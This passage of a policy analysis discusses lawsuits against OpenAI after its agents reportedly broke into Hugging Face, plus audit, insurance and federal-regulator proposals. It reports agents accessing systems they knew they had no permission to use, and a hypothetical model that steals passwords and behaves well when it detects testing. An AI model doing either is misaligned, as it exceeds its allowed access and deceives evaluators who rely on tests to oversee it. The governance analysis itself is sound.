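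OpenAI says it is working on the problem of misaligned models and that the suit unfairly targets it for something faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic's incidents give that reply some support, but they don't excuse OpenAI, because each lab should prepare for a danger that all of them know about.

### Proof, delay and blame for what an agent does

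Florida's case shows how slowly courts can move. The state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the risks of ChatGPT on June 1, before the break-in, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The case then moved to federal court, and the two sides spent part of the summer arguing over which court should hear it. In September, a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, before Florida had obtained any order.

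On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan (2026), *Stop calling it safe*). Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, argued that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz (2026), *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The request cited the agents' intrusions into outside servers and government websites (Sutton (2026), *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). No ruling had become public by early December.

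An injunction is the fastest tool a court has, but this one would be hard to apply. The judge would have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail and how to tell whether it worked. Judges are not experts in training models, so the court would probably need outside specialists to inspect OpenAI. A Florida state judge might also hesitate to halt a California company's work when a less drastic order could protect Floridians.

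Proof is another obstacle. To show that OpenAI's public statements about its testing were misleading, California needs to know what OpenAI's staff knew when the company made them, and most of that evidence is inside OpenAI. The complaint's claims, including that OpenAI's culture puts growth before safety, are still allegations.

The least settled question is who is responsible when an agent does something no person ordered. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had attacked Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did, it would probably count as a crime and lead to an indictment or sanctions. But computer crime laws usually depend on what someone knew or intended, and OpenAI's staff did not tell the agents to attack.

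Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face hack, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on two California laws (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). One prohibits "knowingly and without permission" accessing a computer system or causing someone else to access it. The other, in force since January 2026, says that a defendant who developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

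The newer law removes one defense, but LASST may still have difficulty proving that OpenAI acted knowingly. Some of the agents recognized in their reasoning that they had no permission, but a court may not treat that as the company's knowledge. LASST could point instead to the staff who saw agents reach the internet in late May, and to the alert on June 27. OpenAI could answer that neither showed an attack on Hugging Face, which came later. The newer law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff," and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's, so OpenAI may argue that the wrong party is suing.

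California's own case depends less on what OpenAI knew about this particular attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state may find it easier to prove that OpenAI should have expected such an attack than that anyone there knew its agents were inside Hugging Face.

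## Private auditors and an industry standards body

California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face break-in. A lawsuit can uncover what went wrong and make a company change, but it usually comes only after the harm. Under several proposals, private specialists would examine developers earlier, partly because government agencies have too few people who understand frontier models. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

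The main designs are a market of licensed verifiers, a single industry-funded body that checks its members, and a profession of accredited auditors under a public supervisor.

### Verifiers that compete to certify developers

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to certify developers. The system would work like this:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, for example that models should not help novices make biological weapons.
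2. Private organizations apply for licenses by showing that they can test for those outcomes.
3. A developer chooses one of the licensed IVOs and pays it.
4. The IVO designs the tests, examines the developer and certifies it if it passes.
5. The government monitors the IVOs and revokes the license of any that certify too easily.

Gabriel Weil of the Institute for Law & AI credits the scholar Gillian Hadfield with developing "regulatory markets," in which developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, argued for a version called "private governance," which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

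Supporters expect competition to improve the tests. An IVO with a faster or more accurate method could win business from its rivals, and it could replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature.

Fathom's state bills make certification voluntary, so they need to give developers a reason to seek it. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the reward as some legal immunity for companies that prove they meet safety standards. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* describes a milder version, a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer took enough care. In a lawsuit, the court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise.

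Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law passed in spring 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department can approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't protect them completely. The version of California's SB 813 that Weil described in July offered a full shield against lawsuits over harm. California has since adopted a system of state-approved IVOs, which is also voluntary.

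A developer that can be sued has a reason to fix any danger it can fix cheaply, whether or not an auditor asked about it. With a certificate that fully shielded it from lawsuits, the developer would have much less reason to fix dangers that the IVO doesn't test for.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

Most American brokerage firms have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members. FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

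Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI on July 14, 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Lower-scoring models from startups and universities would be exempt.

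At first, developers would volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and could look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the process proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

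The standards body would update its tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually build its own secret ones, so that companies can't train their models to pass them. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

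The Trump administration was soon considering a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But by September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were working on a more private version. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks began before Dario Amodei's September essay. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

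Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body by early 2027 without government supervision, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), but a public-private version stalled (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026).

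SAFA would turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices, write rules for reporting incidents and decide who is qualified to audit a model or a laboratory. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself, as CAISI does. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about running SAFA.

Without a law behind it, SAFA would lack the power that makes FINRA effective. FINRA can generally stop a broker from dealing with the public by expelling it, but SAFA couldn't stop an expelled developer from releasing models. Developers could also refuse to join. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

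Giving the body legal power could run into constitutional barriers. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warns of them in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), although he sees a serious case for delegating regulation to private experts. American courts generally expect a public agency to supervise a private body that regulates others. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court decided that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A FINRA for AI might therefore be slow to act against a dangerous developer unless the supervising agency could review its decisions within days.

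The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also raises a security problem that FINRA has never faced. A body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings might be national secrets.

### Accredited auditors under a public supervisor

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes auditing standards and inspects audit firms. A firm must register with the board, which can fine the firm or revoke its registration, before auditing companies listed in the United States. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget and rules.

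An industry standards body for AI would accredit audit firms and re-examine some of their work. It could also require a minimum AI Assurance Level, so that a few weeks of queries to a finished model would not count as a full audit. The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, preferably through independent directors. California will register AI auditors from 2029 under AB 1405, which is a step toward this design.

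In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) identifies a real gap in the White House accord, which never defines who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent review of auditors' work. For instance, an auditor should not assess controls it helped design. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from such rules.

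Accounting auditors also check accounts against principles that someone else wrote. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that AI has no agreed standard even for what makes an audit rigorous. An AI version of the PCAOB could ensure that auditors work carefully, but another body would have to decide how safe a model should be.

Stock exchanges could also require audits, now that developers are selling shares to the public. In December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange asked the SEC to approve standards that would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). An exchange can impose such rules only on companies it lists, so a developer could avoid them by listing elsewhere.

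| | Licensed IVOs | FINRA-style body | Accredited auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Government sets outcomes, and each IVO designs its tests | The body, with federal supervision in Hassabis's version | A standards body for developers, and the public supervisor for auditors |
| Who picks the checker | The developer | Nobody, if the body tests its members itself | The developer, preferably through independent directors |
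| Who pays | The developer | Mostly the industry, through a common fund | The developer |
| Who can withdraw the checker's license | Government | The body, for any outside auditors it approves | The public supervisor |

### Why developers might hire lenient referees

Weil's main objection to IVOs is that developers would hire the organizations that evaluate them. An IVO that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. Competition, which is supposed to improve the tests, could therefore make them worse. Financial auditing has the same weakness. POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie* notes that large companies can pay their auditors tens of millions of dollars a year and can fire them. Gelter and Gurrea Martínez (2019) add that auditors may want to sell the client other services.

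Credit ratings are the best-known warning about having companies pay their own evaluators. Companies usually pay an agency to rate the bonds they issue, and before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. Coffee (2011) writes in *Ratings Reform* that few disinterested observers doubt that inflated ratings made the crisis worse. Congress passed reforms in 2010, but Partnoy (2017) concluded in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that they had failed.

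The Progressive Policy Institute defends the system, finding that ratings paid for by issuers give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even during the crisis, mortgage investments with better ratings defaulted less often. The ratings could still have been inflated, because an agency can rank investments in the right order while rating all of them too highly. An investor choosing between two bonds may care mostly about the order, but a government deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the rating itself to be accurate.

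A fictional IVO shows how strong the temptation could be. It expects to earn $50 million from a developer over the next five years, and failing the developer's new model would raise its chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points. Honesty would therefore cost it $15 million on average. If leniency could cost the IVO its license, worth $60 million, the government would have to catch more than 25% of lenient certificates to make honesty pay:

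**$15 million ÷ $60 million = 25%**

Suppose the government re-checks one certificate in five and recognizes a lenient one half the time. It would catch only 10% of lenient certificates, so leniency would cost the IVO an average of $6 million, compared with $15 million for honesty. The government could re-check more certificates, or it could stop the developer from choosing the IVO. If the developer had no choice, honesty would no longer cost the IVO $15 million, and even a 10% chance of detection would be enough to deter leniency.

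### When factories in Gujarat stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested almost exactly this change. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed the system:

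- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. According to independent measurements, 59% exceeded it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

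The factories responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much emissions vary between factories. The average cut was modest, but the largest cuts came from the worst polluters, where an honest audit should matter most.

This experiment is the best evidence against letting companies choose their auditors, because the factories were assigned to the two groups at random. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Central payment without re-checks might have achieved much less.

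The AI industry could easily copy central payment. Each developer could pay a fee to a public fund, which would pay the auditors. This would also help small evaluators, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes as at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do the same job. There are only a few frontier developers, and an evaluator that knows biology can't necessarily replace one that studies deception. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. A public body could still choose the lead auditor and replace it every few years.

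Re-checks would be harder still, because two competent technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, while a model may behave differently when a test is repeated. Researchers at Transluce also found in August that frontier models behaved differently depending on who they inferred the user to be. The effects were small on average, but they mean a second evaluator could get a different result even if the first had been honest. A supervisor would therefore have to examine an auditor's methods and evidence as well as the result.

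The experiment also depended on a regulator that could order a polluting factory to close. A truthful report about a dangerous model would be much less useful if nobody could act on it.

### What two industry clubs achieved

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program resembles SAFA more closely than FINRA does. Chemical companies created it after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow common safety and environmental practices, but in its early years the program had no outside certification and did not expel companies that fell short.

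*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and nonmembers of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in the United States from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After the program began, members improved no faster than nonmembers, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. The industry later made outside certification a condition of membership.

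A company with a bad record could therefore gain respectability by joining without improving. AI developers would find it harder to go unnoticed among other members, since journalists and researchers already watch each of them. But they can still hide what happens inside the company, and SAFA would have the same weakness if it could not punish its members.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most encouraging example of industry self-regulation. American power companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Its teams, which include staff from other power companies, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so those with badly run plants face embarrassment in front of their peers. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings.

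Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why companies accepted this. Another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against every plant, so each company had a reason to care how well the others operated. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following two decades, although stricter federal regulation probably helped too.

INPO needed that regulation. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its problems fixed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and top executives soon left. Even together, INPO and the NRC failed to catch corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in time. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid.

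Frontier developers also depend on each other's safety, because a catastrophe caused by one could bring harsh restrictions on all, but they compete fiercely. In INPO's early years, most American power companies sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by letting a neighbor's engineers inspect their plants. By contrast, an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn valuable secrets. SAFA could use its own permanent staff instead, but it would lose some of the expertise that makes INPO's inspections useful.

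### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

American aviation shows the risk of a regulator relying on a company's own experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them and decides their promotions.

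Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without key FAA officials knowing. In 2020, a House committee investigating the crashes cited a Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

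An outside AI auditor would be more independent than a developer's employees, but constant contact with them could weaken that independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called Amodei's plan to put evaluators alongside staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo worried that auditors who join the staff for drinks every Friday will find it hard to criticize people who have become almost their friends, but still wants auditors to have close contact with staff: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Rotating the auditors and paying them from outside the company would reduce the risk without keeping them away from engineers.

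The change to MCAS has a more direct parallel in AI. A certificate should lapse if a developer gives a model new tools, trains it further or removes a safeguard, because the auditor examined a different version. But aviation had advantages that AI lacks, including detailed safety standards and decades of crash investigations. The FAA could also ground every 737 MAX in the country, while a private auditor has no power to take a model out of use.

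### Whether insurers would make better referees

Weil would replace the IVO with a liability insurer, which loses money when it misjudges the risk. Frontier developers would have to buy at least a minimum amount of coverage set by the government. The insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO, charge more for dangerous practices, and stop covering a developer that didn't fix a fault. A large training run or the release of model weights would trigger a new assessment.

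Product safety testing in the United States began in a similar way. Underwriters Laboratories started in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid for fire damage. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might injure. AI is different because it can harm people who aren't the developer's customers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not an OpenAI customer at the time.

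Insurance could also make developers care about harm that they could never pay for. In the earlier fictional example, a safeguard that halved a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster was worth only $250 million to a company with $50 billion to lose. Suppose the company must now insure itself for $100 billion. The insurer expects to pay:

- **Without the safeguard:** 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion
- **With the safeguard:** 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million

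If the premium reflects these costs, the safeguard saves the company $500 million, twice as much as before. But it is worth $5 billion to society, so the company would still underspend on safety, though by less than it would without insurance.

This only works if the insurer can tell that the safeguard halves the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers usually can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security, so insurers learned to price bad security but did little to improve it.

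CSIS mainly describes insurance for businesses that use AI. A law could give a frontier developer's insurer much better access, but someone would then have to examine the developer's models and staff, and people qualified to do this are as scarce for an insurer as for an IVO.

Insurers may not want the business, either. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Weil thinks the system is working as it should if a developer can't afford its premium and has to slow down. That is true if the premium is high because the developer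 is dangerous, but an insurer that doesn't understand AI could also charge a careful developer more than it can afford.

Charging too little could be the worse mistake. Insurers compete for customers, as IVOs would. An insurer that underprices the risk of a rare disaster may look successful for years, as a reckless developer can, and the managers who set the price may have retired before the first claim.

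Insurance is weakest for the largest disasters. Weil accepts that an insurer facing a loss far beyond its means has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones, and wants public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses, so that a company pays for a catastrophe it almost caused.

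These additions weaken one of the proposal's main attractions. Weil argues that a government could supervise insurers without knowing much about AI, since it would mostly check that they had enough money. But public oversight of the most extreme risks would need experts who can judge whether a model poses them. A government with such experts could also have them check IVOs.

Two other proposals try to make more money available to cover extreme risks. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurred. This avoids the risk of an insurer being unable to pay, but the bonds could cover only as much damage as investors were willing to finance.

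*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that frontier developers would own together. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Cristian Trout, who co-wrote the paper, works for the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

A mutual insurer would add a financial incentive to INPO's logic, because each developer would pay for the others' carelessness. It would also have a reason to fund research that no single company would pay for. A LawAI blog post makes the same point about fire insurance, where a homeowner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit and an insurer that covers the whole street gets much more of it. But the mutual's owners would be the companies it had to discipline, and they might all prefer lower premiums to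 stricter rules.

### Conditions for an audit to change anything

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), quoted by Rubio-Licht, said outside assessment needs a "clear allocation of responsibilities" as well as the measurement standards, reporting channels and duty to fix problems mentioned earlier. Without that allocation, Bogen said, evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise." Each of the three designs meets some of these conditions better than others.

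A FINRA-style body has the advantage on measurement standards because it would give every developer the same tests. Competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) might each use a different test, which helps them experiment but makes their certificates hard to compare. Accredited auditors would need another organization to supply the standard. The Council on Foreign Relations wants the work of defining "safe" to be funded only from outside the industry, though companies could fund shared testing equipment. That would protect the most important decision from the companies' influence without asking taxpayers to buy all the computing power.

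A developer that receives an unfavorable draft assessment from an IVO might end the contract and hire another IVO before anyone else finds out. The government could prevent this by requiring every IVO to report failed assessments and lost clients directly to it. A public supervisor of accredited auditors could require the same. Under the September plan, SAFA would have no government body above it to receive such reports.

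Someone has to be responsible for the gaps between narrow assessments, which is easier to arrange with a single testing body than with several firms that each examine one danger. But a single body's mistake could affect every developer, whereas competing auditors might make different mistakes.

Deciding who is qualified would be political as well as technical. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has influenced much AI safety work. A government that distrusts the movement could deny those evaluators licenses even if they are among the most capable. Published criteria and a right to appeal would make that harder.

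Private bodies can impose a duty to fix problems only if a law, a contract or an insurer attaches consequences to a failed assessment. Hassabis's standards body could keep a model off the American market once Congress made its tests mandatory. An insurer could cancel a developer's legally required policy. Under a voluntary IVO scheme, a developer that fails doesn't get the certificate or the legal protection, but it can still release the model.

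## Proposals for a federal regulator

If a private verifier refuses to certify a model, only a law can keep it off the market. By early December 2026, members of Congress had drawn up three detailed plans for a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block uncertified models. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had stopped a fourth plan in September, and none had become law.

### The four plans

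The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would have overridden some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Seven weeks later the two representatives introduced a reworked bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

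Policy Gradients, a Foundation for American Innovation publication, supports the July bill and explains that it relies on two private checks. A federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether each very large developer's safety framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk if followed. An auditor would certify that the developer follows it. Larkfield, the fictional developer that kept every promise in a useless framework, would pass the audit but should fail the IVO's review.

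The bill would also require reports of incidents that California's law leaves out. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents, without mentioning injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but the public might not have seen the report because the bill sets up a confidential reporting channel. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that the bill would exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests and protect IVOs from most lawsuits over the harms they assess. Victims could still sue over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, but an IVO that was only careless would mainly risk losing its license.

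On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). The revision would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

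Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his news release, republished by Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That is partly true, since the government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market and persuaded OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, but Trump's June executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

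The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined in November and released as a discussion draft soon afterward, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as those OpenAI's agents took against Hugging Face. CAISI, the federal testing body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

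Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board that would have access to models 45 days before release. Trump's executive order sets an access window of up to 30 days, which is voluntary for developers.

The three plans still under discussion compare as follows:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models or companies | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
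| What the developer must satisfy | Its framework duties, with no binding federal safety standards | The conditions for a license | Safety standards set by the government |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Government can block a release, and issue emergency orders |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
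| Status in early December 2026 | Revised version announced November 19 | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |

### One model under two regimes

Suppose Larkfield builds a model called Heron that is very good at breaking into computer networks. During long tasks, Heron also sometimes takes passwords that nobody gave it. Staff start using it inside the company in January, and Larkfield wants to sell it from April.

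Under a system like MONITOR's, Larkfield needs permission before it can release Heron. It gives Heron to an IVO in February, and the testers find the hacking ability within days. The regulator refuses approval until Larkfield adds classifiers that block dangerous requests, so no customer gets the unprotected version. But Heron detects that it is being tested and doesn't steal any passwords, so the regulator approves it without knowing about the thefts.

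Under FRONTIER, Larkfield can release Heron in April without anyone's approval. If the IVO reviewed Larkfield's framework properly, the company has already replaced its 20 questions with serious tests, and Heron may well have the same classifiers. If the IVO was careless, customers get the unprotected model. In May, one of them catches Heron taking passwords and tells the Commerce Department. The July text lets Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials have to decide whether a few stolen passwords amount to one. Even a suspension that same day can't undo what Heron has already done.

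| Heron's danger | Approval before release | Intervention after release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can detect it | Stops the model before customers use it | Depends on the company's own framework, or on a warning after release |
| It appears only in real use | Misses it at first | Can stop the model but can't reverse the harm |
| There is none, but a bad test suggests otherwise | Delays a safe model | Leaves a safe model on sale unless Commerce makes the same mistake |
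| Larkfield never releases the model | Misses it, if approval covers only release | Can stop it, if Commerce finds out |

The two methods can work together, since a licensing law could let the regulator withdraw approval when new evidence appears. Neither helps much once a developer has published a model's weights, although requiring approval gives the regulator a chance to object before publication.

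The internal model is the hardest case. If Larkfield never sells Heron and instead has it write code for its successor, the company never applies for permission to release it, and a regulator that reviews only releases never sees it. The July House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* has a wider purpose, federal oversight of "the development and deployment" of frontier AI, and would let Commerce suspend internal models too. But Commerce would have to hear about the danger from Larkfield or from someone who works there. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in late May without recognizing how serious it was, and an employee who did recognize the danger would have had little help from the July bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* complained that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. (ARI is the advocacy group Americans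 for Responsible Innovation.)

The SAFE AI draft would do better here, because government evaluators would test Heron in January, before Larkfield's staff used it. They might still miss the password thefts in testing, but they would be working inside the company when the thefts began and would have a much better chance of seeing the logs than an official in Washington waiting for a report.

### Too few assessors and unreliable tests

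All of these proposals require people who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one and tests good enough to help them do it, but both are in short supply.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a separate framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. Under that framework, CAISI can't block a model, and a developer can go ahead with the release if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute concludes that the rule binds companies only as far as CAISI has the capacity to enforce it. CAISI would first need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If the requirement took effect before then, developers could release many models that the government had a formal chance to examine but didn't really examine.

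The institute counts roughly five frontier labs. If each releases a major model every 110 days, the rate that Gomez and colleagues cited, the regulator would receive about 17 models a year. Reviewing each for 45 days would take 765 days of testing, so the regulator would need at least two full teams working all year. It would need more teams to cover updates, internal models, or several launches in the same month.

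A government can afford a few such teams, but hiring them is harder because the companies want the same people. The small number of labs is also why the institute doubts the case for building a private industry of assessors from scratch, when government testing could be faster and more independent. This reasoning favors the SAFE AI approach over the IVOs in the other two bills.

Congress could easily neglect to set up the regulator's office. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules, receive incident reports, and license and supervise the IVOs. Three sets of rules were due within 180 days. But the bill did very little to set up the office that would do this work, as the post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* observes.

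More staff would not make a bad test reliable. Imagine that 10 of the next 500 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones:

- **Dangerous models:** the test catches 8 and misses 2.
- **Safe models:** the test passes 441 and wrongly fails 49.

Of the 57 models that fail the test, only 8 are dangerous. A regulator that blocked all 57 would block 49 that are not dangerous, and might soon lose political support. A regulator that used the test only to decide which models to examine more closely would make far fewer mistakes, but would need more experts.

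Limits on the growth of capabilities would be harder still to enforce. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up was so uncertain that, if the law set a limit of twice the old pace, Anthropic could reasonably argue that it had complied and the regulator could reasonably argue that it had not. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it would not stop companies from improving their algorithms. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold total gain. If the law held computing power to that rate but AI-assisted research made efficiency grow sixfold, the total gain would be 18-fold.

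The best reply to the institute is that a legal duty creates the capacity to meet it. If nobody has to hire people to assess frontier models, few will train for the work and few investors will back the firms that employ them. Even the voluntary White House accord has led six companies to look for auditors by December 31. Waiting has also failed in California, where legislators planned to delay an audit requirement so that the auditing industry could grow, and then dropped the requirement.

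Requiring audits can create a supply of auditors without making them reliable. Factories in Gujarat easily found pollution auditors, but those auditors failed to report most violations. A mandate for AI audits could have the same result unless someone checks the auditors' work from the start.

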